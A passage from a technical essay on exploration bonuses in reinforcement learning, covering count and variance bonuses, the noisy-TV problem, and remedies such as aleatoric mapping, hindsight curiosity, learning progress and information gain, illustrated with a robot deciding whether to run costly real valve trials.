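A Bayes-optimal agent can also settle permanently on the worse option. In the three-hour example, the robot gives up the 70 percent opening after one failure. If the true success rate there is 90 percent, the robot has a one in ten chance of abandoning the much better setting after the first hour. The plan was still right given what the robot believed, but the owner may care more about finding the best setting than about acting well on an arbitrary initial belief.

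Performance depends heavily on the agent's initial belief, or prior. Kolter and Ng found that a strong but wrong prior hurt performance on their chain, because it reduced the bonus while supplying a poor model. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) prove a similar result for a newer Bayesian algorithm. They construct a choice between two actions in which a confidently wrong prior makes the agent, with high probability, repeatedly choose the worse one. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues list choosing a suitable way to express prior knowledge among the main difficulties of the Bayesian approach. A designer who distrusts the prior therefore has a reason to make the bonus larger than the Bayesian calculation gives.

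A short planning horizon can also make an agent undervalue trials. A robot that plans for three hours ignores any benefit in the fourth, although the plant may run for decades. The loss of 0.019 units a step in Kolter and Ng's construction adds up to about 1,640 units over ten years of hourly decisions, which could justify many extra trials. Lengthening the horizon is a more direct remedy than raising the bonus, because a Bayes-optimal agent planning for ten years would keep testing for longer without any bonus. A larger bonus has a similar effect, but it also applies to actions whose results will never matter.

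### Matching the bonus to what the agent doesn't know

Several researchers have tried to keep the benefits of a bonus while tying its size more closely to the agent's uncertainty. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, compute the bonus from the spread of the agent's current belief. An observation in one place can then reduce the bonus somewhere else, which cannot happen when the bonus depends only on visit counts. If designers build simulator results into the prior, those results can reduce the bonus before the first real trial.

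Sorg and colleagues tested the idea in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in which the agent has one arrow to kill an unseen monster in a small cave with hidden pits. A breeze means that a pit is next to the agent, and a stench means that the monster is. The agent gets a reward of 1 for killing the monster and loses 0.01 for each other step. Over 500 episodes, the agent with the variance bonus averaged a reward of 0.508. Agents with the two count bonuses averaged 0.293 and 0.291, hardly better than the 0.266 of an agent without a bonus.

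These results used the best scale for each method. For the count bonuses, the best β was 0.012, barely above the step penalty. With a large β/√n bonus, the agent spent most of its time on safe moves, such as turning in circles, from which it learned nothing. Even the variance bonus sometimes exceeded the value of the information, since the agent occasionally kept locating pits after it had found the monster.

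Lee and Oh observe in *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (2025) that algorithms with the best worst-case guarantees often do worse in practice than an older algorithm with a weaker guarantee, because their bonuses are built for the worst case. Their own bonus is c/N, where N is the visit count, and it achieves the best possible growth rate of regret. This is compatible with Kolter and Ng's second theorem because c is not fixed. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of planned episodes, so planning four times as many episodes about doubles the bonus.

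Ma and Lee object to adding a bonus to an unreliable reward estimate at all, since this can cause unnecessary exploration. They use a weighted average:

r = (1 − P) × estimated task reward + P × uncertainty

where P is the agent's uncertainty about the action as a fraction of its maximum. As the agent learns, the weight moves to the task reward. On the five-state chain, this earned 3,473 units in 1,000 steps, against 3,430 for Kolter and Ng's bonus and 3,078 without a bonus. The gain over the older bonus is small, and the formula has a drawback for real trials. The weight applies to the entire task reward, including costs the designers already know. At P = 0.9, a certain 1 unit of pump wear would count as only 0.1.

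Estimating uncertainty about long-run value is harder with large neural networks. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that common methods became overconfident in gaps between the training data. Standard training also mixed the random functions used to represent uncertainty into the reward signal, and the networks gradually lost their ability to adapt. Fixing these problems improved both exploration and task reward in simulated control. But their final algorithm passes on only the size of each error and drops its sign, because this led to better exploration. Positive and negative errors therefore can't cancel, so their sizes add up along a path, much as the standard deviations did in O'Donoghue and colleagues' chain.

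Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) want agents to be more optimistic about untried actions in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. When an agent learns values from experience, a bonus in the reward changes its estimates only after the agent has received that bonus, so the bonus cannot attract the agent to an action for the first time. They instead add the bonus directly to the estimated value, and design it so that it can shrink to zero. Their method outperformed random network distillation on several standard exploration problems. On a real plant, this method would draw the agent more strongly toward settings that nobody has tried.

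Posterior sampling uses no bonus. In each episode, the agent draws one model at random from its current belief and follows the best policy for that model. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any prior, the method's regret averaged over that prior grows at the best worst-case rate. With |S| states, |A| actions and K episodes of H steps, that rate is √(|S||A|H³K), apart from logarithmic factors. So an agent can have a strong guarantee without inflated rewards, although this guarantee holds only on average over the prior and assumes that the agent can sample and plan exactly. Posterior sampling can still explore too much. In Ma and Lee's tests, it scaled poorly on a grid with one distant reward, probably because it drew new models too often and kept exploring near the end.

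None of these methods compares a real trial with other evidence the agent could still collect more easily. They estimate how uncertain the agent is now, but do not account for how much a simulation it has not yet run could reduce that uncertainty.

### Cheap trials and costly ones

The harm from an oversized bonus depends mostly on how long each trial takes and what damage it can do. The 400 trials in the earlier example take 20 minutes in a simulator, at three seconds each. If the simulator can reset after every failure, a designer may reasonably accept 380 unnecessary runs to guarantee finding the best setting. On the real plant, the same 400 trials take almost 17 days, and each one causes wear and risks permanent damage.

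PAC-MDP guarantees limit the number of steps on which an agent's policy is more than ε worse than the optimal policy. They count each of these steps equally, whether it wastes a little electricity or bursts a seal. Designers can use a large exploration bonus while training the robot in a simulator and remove it before the robot controls the plant, so that it doesn't repeat the same exploration on the real valve.

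## Reward for outcomes that cannot be predicted: the noisy-TV problem

Even an oversized count bonus eventually shrinks as the agent repeats an action, but a surprise bonus may never shrink if the real machine keeps producing unpredictable readings.

### The thought experiment

Burda and colleagues describe an agent whose reward is the error of its *forward model*, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The agent's environment contains a television showing white noise. Each frame is independent of the frames before it, so the error stays high however long the agent watches. Everywhere else, the error falls as the agent learns, so the agent ends up in front of the television. A coin it could flip would attract it in the same way.

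*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the same flaw. Schmidhuber's earlier design rewarded an agent whenever its model's prediction was wrong. As the model improved, the reward was supposed to fall, so that the agent would get "bored" and move on. But in a partly random environment, such an agent will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of prediction error. In a test world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the new agent's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than that of an agent exploring at random.

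*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested the idea in 2018 by putting a television the agent could control in a simulated 3D maze. The agent could then reward itself by operating the television, without making any progress. This was a harder test than a screen that flickers by itself, because Pathak and colleagues' features leave out things the agent can't influence, whereas the agent's own actions change the channel.

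The same study shows why researchers could overlook the problem. Agents trained on curiosity alone outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on the features they used, but most of those games contain very little randomness.

### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

1. The model has seen too few similar examples. The robot has never opened the valve to 70 percent, so it predicts the flow badly.
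2. The outcome is random. Turbulence makes the flow meter jitter by an amount that nothing recorded beforehand could reveal.
3. The model lacks necessary information or is too simple. Cooling depends on the outdoor temperature, say, and the robot has no outdoor thermometer.
4. Training has failed to find the best model available. The logs contain the right pattern, but the learning algorithm has settled on a worse one.

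Prediction error is useful as an exploration bonus only to the extent that it comes from a lack of examples. In practice, the agent measures the combined error from all four sources, and the bonus rewards all of it.

The distinction matters for real trials because each problem has a different solution. If the robot lacks examples, more trials will help, although simulated ones may be enough. If it lacks an outdoor thermometer, its errors at 70 percent will look like noise, and a cheap sensor will remove them when even a thousand more trials won't. If training has failed, the robot should train again on the data it already has. And if the outcome is random, the only useful thing left to learn is how widely it varies.

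Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation to avoid errors from randomness and from missing information. Its target is fixed, and designers can choose a predictor that can imitate it exactly. Later experiments showed that this design isn't enough to solve the noisy-TV problem.

### Why the reward never fades

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, point out that with unlimited experience a surprise reward converges to the entropy of the outcome and not to zero. This follows from splitting the average reward into two parts:

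average surprise = H(s′ | s, a) + D_KL( true distribution ‖ agent's model )

As before, s, a and s′ are the state, the action and the next state. The divergence D_KL here measures how wrong the model is, and it falls to zero as the agent learns. The entropy H is a property of the world, so learning doesn't affect it.

The two parts become more unequal as the agent gathers more data. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin but starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely. Over the first 10 tosses, it earns a total of 10.75 bits of surprise reward on average, of which 10 come from the coin's entropy and 0.75 from the agent's ignorance of the bias. Over the first 1,000 tosses, it earns about 1,004 bits on average, of which only about 4 come from its ignorance.

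A new valve setting that always gives the same result earns reward only until the agent learns that result. If the agent initially considers 1,024 results equally likely, the first trial earns 10 bits and later trials earn nothing. Eleven tosses of the coin earn more than that. The agent may still try the valve first, because one trial earns 10 bits and one toss earns only one. But the coin keeps earning reward after the agent has learned the valve's result, so it becomes more attractive by comparison as the agent learns more about everything else.

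Squared error behaves the same way. Its average is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true mean, plus the variance of the outcome, and only the distance shrinks with learning. Rescaling the reward, as random network distillation does, divides the rewards for the coin and the valve by the same number, so the coin's reward is still larger. Reducing the bonus relative to the task reward helps, but it also reduces the reward for things the agent could learn.

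### Noise the agent can switch on

Researchers had thought that several methods could withstand noise. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) tested these methods with noise that depends on the agent's actions. In a grid of connected rooms, the agent had a button whose only effect was to replace about half of its next observation with random values. An agent using random network distillation explored well without the button and poorly with it.

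They then ran tests in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, adding an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The agents received only the intrinsic reward. The agent using random network distillation was drawn to the photographs, and so was one using Pathak and colleagues' features. An *ensemble* also failed in both games, although it had withstood the button in the grid of rooms. This method trains several forward models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree, on the theory that models of pure noise should eventually all predict the same average.

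The likely explanation is that noise can keep producing new images. Random network distillation rewards unfamiliar images, and a random image is nearly always unfamiliar. A screen with only 200 black-or-white pixels can show about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ patterns, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that both random network distillation and ensembles fail when the trap contains many new states. A count bonus has a similar weakness if it counts observations, as the random display in Viteri and colleagues' alarm example showed.

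Jarrett and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze where the agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it. Random network distillation coped with blocks that moved at random. It did worse when random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, and much worse when the agent could produce them by standing still. With noise in a quarter of the frames, the agent saw the maze clearly in the rest, but an agent that could produce the noise was not guaranteed a clear view.

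Real machines have many controls that can produce unpredictable outcomes. A robot can make a flow meter's reading jitter by opening a valve until the flow becomes turbulent, or cause unpredictable vibrations by switching a pump on and off.

### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own remedy is to have the agent predict how wrong it will be. The network makes two predictions for each action: the average next state μ and the variance v around it. The bonus is

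b = ‖s′ − μ‖² − w × (total predicted variance)

where w sets how much of the variance to subtract. In front of the television, the error is large, but the agent expected a large error, so the bonus is close to zero. They call an agent with this reward an *aleatoric mapping agent*, because it learns where the aleatoric uncertainty is.

Such an agent must not be able to excuse every error by predicting a huge variance. For each number it predicts, the network therefore minimizes

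(error²/v) + c log v

A larger v reduces the first term but raises the second. The sum is lowest when v equals the average squared error divided by c. With c at 1, the predicted variance equals the average squared error, so the subtraction is exact. With c at 10, the network predicts only a tenth of that error, so with w at 1 the television still gives 90 percent of its original reward.

The method worked well in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' tests. The button in the grid of rooms hardly affected its exploration, and it explored far better than the other methods in the two games with random photographs. They also found a trap that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist. The player robs banks in a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the player leaves and comes back. An agent using Pathak and colleagues' features explored at first but ended up repeatedly leaving and returning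 while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or the banks' new locations. Subtracting the predicted variance from the same agent's reward stopped this. A version working directly from pixels explored well in four of five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth.

The results depend heavily on the setting c. In the grid of rooms with the television, raising c from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of new states from 92 to 5, because the observations there made the network less likely to predict variance. In Mario, a c of 10 gave the greatest distance without the television (1,092 units) and the shortest with it (451). A designer would therefore need some idea of how noisy the environment is before choosing c, and on a real plant, finding that out takes real trials.

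A more basic limitation, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge, is that variance estimates can be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, and those are the observations an exploration bonus is supposed to find. If the network predicts too much variance at a new valve setting, the robot overlooks something it could learn. If the network predicts too little, the robot keeps seeking out noise until the estimate improves.

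### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues propose testing an agent's understanding by whether it can explain an outcome afterwards, even if it couldn't predict it. Suppose you bet that a die will land on six, and you lose. You couldn't have predicted the loss, but you can work out afterwards that the die must have shown one to five, which under the rules means you lose. Another bet would therefore teach you nothing, even though you can't predict its result. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't explain the loss even afterwards, and might learn something from more bets.

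To apply this idea, the agent trains two networks:

- A *generator* looks at the state, the action and the actual outcome, and produces a summary Z of whatever chance contributed.
- A *reconstructor* tries to recover the outcome from the state, the action and Z.

The reward is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any dependence of Z on the state and action. Without the penalty, the generator could copy the outcome into Z, making the reconstruction perfect and leaving the agent with no reward for exploring. The penalty prevents this by limiting Z to what the state and action couldn't have predicted. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero once the agent has learned everything it can, provided the networks can represent the true process and training finds the best solution.

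They added the method to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity algorithm that rewards prediction error. In the maze, the original algorithm hardly got past the second of four checkpoints when the blocks wandered at random. When it could produce noise by standing still, it stood still endlessly. The hindsight version explored as well with every kind of noise as without any, although it took slightly longer to adapt to random pixels.

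The Montezuma's Revenge experiments used *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new one. With only the intrinsic reward, the original algorithm immediately stopped making progress, while the hindsight version explored most of the rooms. Both did equally well without sticky actions, so the protection did not reduce performance when the game was predictable. The hindsight version also improved on the original in most of the ten hardest Atari exploration games. However, that comparison used one run per game, so it is weaker evidence than the maze and Montezuma's Revenge experiments, which used three.

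Sticky actions resemble a real control problem more closely than a television does. A worn valve may not respond to every command, and a robot rewarded for surprise could keep sending commands because it cannot predict which ones will fail.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Learning-progress methods return to Schmidhuber's proposal and reward the agent for *learning progress*, the improvement in its predictions. In the simplest form, the agent computes its error on an observation, trains on that observation, computes the error again and takes the decrease as its reward. White noise should give no reward on average, because training on one random frame doesn't help the agent predict the next.

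A single observation is a poor measure of progress, however. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, therefore train a second network to predict how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

b = predicted log error of the old model − log error of the new model

With pure noise, the old and new models are equally wrong on average, so the bonus is about zero. Hou and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, including noise that follows a bell curve, the bonus is zero only when the agent has gained no information about its model. They also show that comparing errors on single samples can make the bonus negative even when the agent has learned something.

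In their first test, the agent saw pairs of handwritten digits. A zero always led to the same zero, and a one led to a random digit from two to nine. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping reward took about 400 steps to reach zero. Until then it differed between the random and predictable pairs, so an agent using it could temporarily prefer the random ones.

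Hou and colleagues also tested seven methods on the underpowered-car problem, with and without an action that froze the car and produced random readings. The table shows how much of the state space some of these methods covered.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
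| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in Pathak and colleagues' features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least, but it started well behind the ensemble. With noise, it led the ensemble by only six points across five runs, and its own results varied by more than twice that, so the test doesn't establish which is better. Aleatoric mapping did much worse than in the experiments that introduced it, which suggests that its success depends on the environment and the settings.

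Learning progress did better in larger environments. In a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, it visited more states than any other method, both when one wall displayed random pixels and when an idle action produced random photographs. Without noise, another method did slightly better. In Space Invaders, learning progress lost 3.9 percent of its score when the researchers added noise, while the method with the best score in the unmodified game lost its entire score.

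Rewarding learning progress has a weakness even without noise. If the agent can't learn something yet, perhaps because it must first learn something else, its predictions don't improve and it gets the same reward as for white noise. This was partly deliberate, because Schmidhuber wanted agents to begin with the easy parts of the world. On a real plant, it could lead the robot to dismiss as random a slow fault, such as a leak that develops over weeks.

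### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the idea that an agent should get credit for reducing its errors across everything it has seen. They show that this is approximately the same as rewarding it at each step with

b = current error − error that will remain after training

A second network, the *critic*, estimates the remaining error by training on the forward model's error just after each update. Estimating how predictable something is should be easier than predicting it, so the critic can identify noise before the forward model has finished learning. The same formula covers the older methods. It gives the ordinary surprise reward if the remaining error is assumed to be zero, and the simplest form of learning progress if the error after a single update is used instead.

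The test world is a grid of 30 × 30 cells, and each cell shows the agent 200 black-or-white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern, while cells in the right half show new random pixels on every visit. The agent starts on the right, at the border, and takes 35,000 steps. Its score is the forward model's average error on the left half, the only half the model can learn.

The best possible prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. Over 200 pixels, the error is √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07. A model that had learned nothing about the left half and predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have the same error on that half.

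| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for surprise stopped going to the left half within a few thousand steps and learned essentially nothing about it. Random network distillation did almost as badly when it received the pixels but beat random movement when it received the agent's position. The outcome therefore depends on whether the input contains the noise, and designers can't always remove noise from a robot's inputs as easily as they can replace a picture with a grid position.

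One-step learning progress, the original remedy, performed worse than no intrinsic reward. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to a single sample being unreliable. Random movement did well because the grid has no walls, so an agent can wander into the learnable half by chance. Even so, the result shows that a reward that is right on average can make exploration worse.

Curiosity-Critic's agent spent 70.9 percent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable left half, compared with 42.6 percent for random movement. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells first came within 5 percent of the true value after about 400 steps. When given the true noise level, the agent spent 95.3 percent of its last 5,000 steps there, so with the critic's estimate it still wasted many visits on the noisy half, even though the estimate was good. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only on this grid, and they note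 that its behavior with richer observations is unknown.

The critic also can't separate noise from patterns that the forward model is too simple to learn. The remaining error includes those patterns, and the reward for studying them disappears. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of a limited model. But a robot could mistake a real hazard for noise because its model is too small to represent the hazard.

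If the critic's estimate is too low for a noisy cell, the mistake corrects itself, because the agent keeps going back and each visit gives the critic another example. An estimate that is too high for a learnable cell may last much longer, because the agent has less reason to return. But on a real machine, the low estimate is the more wasteful mistake, because every return visit is a real trial.

With all of these remedies, an agent needs some experience of a noise source before it can recognize it. At one real trial an hour, even 150 trials take more than six days. This figure isn't a forecast, because the experiments measured training steps in software, but a method that is fast enough for a video game can still be too slow for a cooling plant.

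### People in a partly random maze

People are also drawn to random outcomes. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a maze of 61 states, each shown to participants as a picture. Participants moved to another picture by clicking one of three disks below the current one. Three of the pictures were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Six lay along the path to the goals, and two were traps that sent people back toward the start.

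The other 50 pictures formed a random region with no rewards. Participants could enter it from the fourth picture on the path. Inside, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to a random picture in the region. Participants knew there were three goals, and they had to reach any goal five times. They didn't know how the pictures were connected or whether the maze contained any randomness.

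The path almost always led to the same goal. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million, so in practice each participant found only one goal. It was worth 2, 3 or 4 francs, depending on the participant's group. Modirshanechi and colleagues recruited 63 people and analyzed data from 57, with 21, 19 and 17 in the three groups.

After finding their goal for the first time, many people returned to the random region, even though they could have gone back to the goal. The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the largest share of its time in the random region, and its searches got no shorter over the remaining four rounds. Getting lost doesn't fully explain this, because when people drew a map at the end, at least 75 percent got each link along the path right, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly.

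Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four models to people's choices. Three added an intrinsic reward, one for novelty, one for surprise and one for information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward but started with optimistic expectations. The novelty model fitted best, followed by the information-gain model. In the last round, the novelty model predicted more than 60 percent of individual choices, compared with a third for random guessing.

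Their measure of novelty explains why the attraction can persist. A picture's novelty is −log of its share of past visits. Someone who stayed in the random region would eventually see each of the 50 pictures about 2 percent of the time. Each picture would therefore still have a novelty of about 5.6 bits after hundreds of viewings, whereas a bonus based on visit counts would have shrunk.

The 2-franc group's behavior is weaker evidence of a noisy-TV effect than it seems, because these people knew that goals worth 3 and 4 francs existed. They had a financial reason to keep searching, and the random region was an obvious place to look. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that continuing to search was rational, but argue that people spent too much of the search in the random region. The 4-franc group gives a cleaner test because its members had already found the best goal. They explored the random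 region less, but some still spent an appreciable share of their time there, even though they could gain nothing from it except the pictures.

The novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of people's choices, not necessarily an account of how they think. The experiment shows that people who understand an environment well can keep sampling a random part of it when they have little or nothing to gain. It isn't evidence that people enjoy white noise, because the random region offered different pictures, which made it more like changing channels or scrolling through videos than watching static.

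### Why surprise favors the real machine

Real trials are usually noisier than simulations. Many simulators return exactly the same result whenever they start from the same state. A real thermometer has measurement error, a real pump vibrates, and an operator who answers the same question twice may use different words. A surprise reward should therefore favor real trials over simulated ones even when the agent has nothing left to learn from either. This is an inference, because no agent in the experiments above could choose between a real machine and a simulation of it.

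Suppose the robot knows everything about running the valve at 30 percent. The simulator always gives the same temperature, so another simulated run earns no surprise reward. The real thermometer displays tenths of a degree and has random errors with a standard deviation of half a degree, so each real reading carries about 4.4 bits of surprise on average. At the 3 units per bit used earlier, the robot earns about 13 units per reading. The marginal value of the reading is zero, so all 13 units are overvaluation. The earlier example deducted only 2 units for each trial. Ten independent thermometers would multiply the reward by ten.

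Mavor-Parker and colleagues had to add a television to their games because the games were mostly predictable. They argue that real applications are likely to contain noise that depends on the agent's actions. For example, a curious warehouse robot could be distracted by another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. Hou and colleagues give sensor noise as an example of aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty.

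A surprise reward doesn't always favor real-world trials. Engineers often add random errors to a simulator to make it more realistic, and if they add as much error as the real sensors produce, the reward will favor neither. If they add more, the robot will prefer the simulator. It would still be collecting noise, though simulated trials cost less than real ones.

Subtracting the expected noise should remove the bias toward real trials if the agent estimates that noise separately for the simulator and the real machine. A single estimate for both could leave almost all of that bias in place. After 10,000 simulated runs and 100 real ones, the combined average surprise at the 30 percent setting would be about 0.04 bits per reading. Subtracting that from a real reading would still leave more than 4.3 bits of noise in the bonus.

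Designers can measure the bias toward real trials before letting the robot explore. They can run a familiar, safe setting repeatedly on the real machine and in the simulator until the robot's predictions stop improving, then compare the bonuses that remain. Those bonuses don't reward learning, so if the bonus is larger on the real machine, the robot has an incentive to run real trials for their noise.

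## Whether rewarding information gain solves the problem

An information-gain reward depends on how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, so noise should not attract the agent as it does under a surprise reward. The argument for using it runs as follows:

1. If the agent already knows how random a source is, another reading from it changes no belief about the world and earns nothing.
2. If the agent does have something to learn, its uncertainty shrinks as it learns, and its expected total reward can't exceed the uncertainty it started with.
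3. The agent therefore explores only as much as there is to learn, and then returns to its task.

In the earlier example of a box with two coins, the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty about which coin it drew. With a reward of 3 units per bit, it can expect at most 3 units in total, even if it tosses that coin a million times.

But an agent can still earn a reward for observing noise if it doesn't know the probabilities in advance. Suppose the real machine displays a random three-digit number at each reading, and the robot doesn't know how often each of the 1,000 numbers comes up. Learning those frequencies is useless, but the robot is rewarded for it. If it starts out treating every set of probabilities as equally likely, it earns 0.61 bits for the first reading. If all the numbers in fact come up equally often, it earns more than 400 bits over the first thousand readings and still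 earns 0.32 bits for the next one. By comparison, the valve trial offers only 0.46 bits after the simulation.

The total reward also has no upper limit if the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as the exact bias of a coin. Each doubling of the number of tosses adds about half a bit. The gain per toss still falls toward zero, so any fixed penalty per toss will eventually make the agent stop. How soon it stops depends on how much reward the designers give per bit.

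### Agents that seek only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) studied a *knowledge-seeking agent*, whose only reward is information gain. The agent assigns a probability to every world it considers possible, updates those probabilities as it observes, and plans to gain as much information as it can about which world it is in. They focused on the case where the possible worlds include every one that a computer program could generate, with or without randomness.

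They show that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The agent may need many real trials to learn this, though the ability could then help it avoid more of them. Until it can predict what an action would do, trying that action may still provide information. Being able to predict the result gives it a reason to leave the valve alone, but the downsides of a trial do not.

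An earlier design, the entropy-seeking agent, receives the surprise reward −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what it then observed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that this objective coincides with information gain if every possible world is deterministic, because surprise then comes only from the agent's ignorance of which world it is in.

Orseau explains in *Dagstuhl Seminar 13321 Reinforcement Learning* that this research began with a shortcoming of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans optimally for reward given its beliefs about all computable worlds. AIXI does not explore its whole environment. A plant owner has the opposite concern, because a robot that can burst a seal is often right to leave part of its environment unexplored.

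*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes BayesExp, an agent that normally plans for task reward but switches to a burst of knowledge-seeking whenever it expects to gain more information than a set threshold. The designers can lower this threshold toward zero over time, so ever smaller gains are enough to start a burst, even though a real trial causes just as much wear as before.

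### An approximation for neural networks

VIME, a 2016 algorithm by Houthooft and colleagues, made information gain usable in continuous control problems, where an agent can't list all possible worlds. For each observed step, VIME estimates how far one training update on that step would shift the means and spreads of the network's weights. The bonus is that shift, expressed as a divergence and multiplied by a scale η.

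Houthooft and colleagues also tested the network's prediction error as a bonus. It did poorly on the three sparse-reward tasks where VIME did well, which supports rewarding information gain over surprise, at least in those tasks. VIME also learned coordinated movement in a harder task where a two-link swimming robot must collect apples and avoid bombs. But agents can get such results without measuring information. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reports that a count bonus matched VIME on the underpowered-car problem and beat it on the swimming task, though it did worse on a simulated running task.

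The claim that the reward runs out is weaker for VIME, which divides each divergence by the median from recent runs. Suppose η is 1 and the median is 0.5 bits, so a divergence of 1 bit gives a reward of 2 units. Later, when the median has fallen to 0.001 bits, a divergence of 0.002 bits gives the same reward, so the reward per bit has risen from 2 units to 1,000.

Houthooft and colleagues argue that this scaling has the same effect as using the absolute values, because the divergences stop varying once the network has learned everything. But until then, the robot can receive as much reward for a tiny refinement as it once did for a major discovery. They also found that too large an η makes the agent prioritize exploration over the task, although a wide range of values worked well in the car problem.

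### Comparing the evidence from two policies

To judge whether a reward leads to good exploration, Viteri and colleagues compare the records that different policies produce. One policy explores at least as well as another if a computer could convert its record into one with the same probability distribution as the other policy's record. The conversion may use random numbers, but the same conversion must work whichever possible world is real. If only the first policy's record can be converted into the other's in this way, the first policy *strictly dominates* the second.

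The error in reproducing an experiment T from an experiment E is

δ(E, T) = min over conversions G of [ max over worlds Q of d( G(E) in Q, T in Q ) ]

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the converted and real records give to any event. The formula takes the best conversion and judges it in the world where it works worst. One policy explores at least as well as another if, for every finite record the other could produce, this error approaches zero as the first policy collects more data.

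The measure also puts an upper bound on a trial's value. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, acting on the converted record instead of the real one lowers the best expected payoff by at most δ. The simulator in the valve example is right 90 percent of the time, so δ is 0.1. Payoffs there range from 0 to 16, so a real trial after the simulation can add at most 1.6 units, whatever the probability that setting B is good. Since the trial costs 2 units, the robot could rule it out without estimating that probability.

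Comparing policies by information gain alone ignores the resources used to collect the evidence, so a policy that needs ten thousand real trials can rank equally with one that gets the same evidence from a single trial.

### Inspecting the alarm

In Viteri and colleagues' alarm example, inspecting the machine at startup strictly dominates skipping the inspection and playing with the display of random digits and colors. This is because the inspecting agent's record shows whether the alarm will ever ring and everything the alarm later does, and a computer can generate the missing display output from the display's known probabilities.

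The reverse conversion fails because, however long the playing agent has waited in silence, its record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any conversion is therefore a guess about what inspection would show, and in one of the two cases that guess is wrong at least half the time. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

A surprise reward still favors playing. Both agents earn 2 bits at startup, but the playing agent then earns 1 bit for each display reading, while the inspecting agent earns nothing from the blank display. The playing agent also knows less, so the alarm surprises it more. Its first check of whether the alarm is ringing earns 0.81 bits on average, compared with 0.5 for the inspecting agent.

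The count bonus favors playing because the active display keeps producing different labels, while inspection leads to a long run of zeros. A reward for *empowerment*, meaning how much the agent's actions can influence a future observation, also favors playing. Pressing buttons changes the digit on the display, which earns the agent one bit per reading even though it learns nothing.

Rewarding information gain favors inspection over only watching the alarm. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about when, if ever, the alarm will ring. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately, and watching the alarm removes the rest over time. An agent that only watches can also gain 2 bits, but only later. Inspection therefore earns more reward over any fixed number of steps, and also whenever the agent discounts later rewards.

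Viteri and colleagues found similar failures in other examples. In one, an agent rewarded for varied actions and outcomes reads an unknown bit only a third of the time. In another, an agent rewarded for spreading its visits evenly over states never runs the informative test.

Rewarding an agent for compressing its record into a shorter description can also fail. Suppose one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit about the world, and the other reveals a coin toss. After the first press, the machine repeats that result forever. If the program that scores the record has no information about which button is which, both kinds of record look alike. For any such program, there is at least one arrangement of the buttons in which a policy that presses the coin-toss button scores at least as high as any other.

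### Four bits at once or three in stages

Even rewards based on changes in belief can favor actions that yield less evidence. Viteri and colleagues give an example with four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent's first action either reveals all four at once or starts a sequence that reveals only three, one per step.

The table compares four rewards without discounting. Each reward measures how the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds change.

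| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
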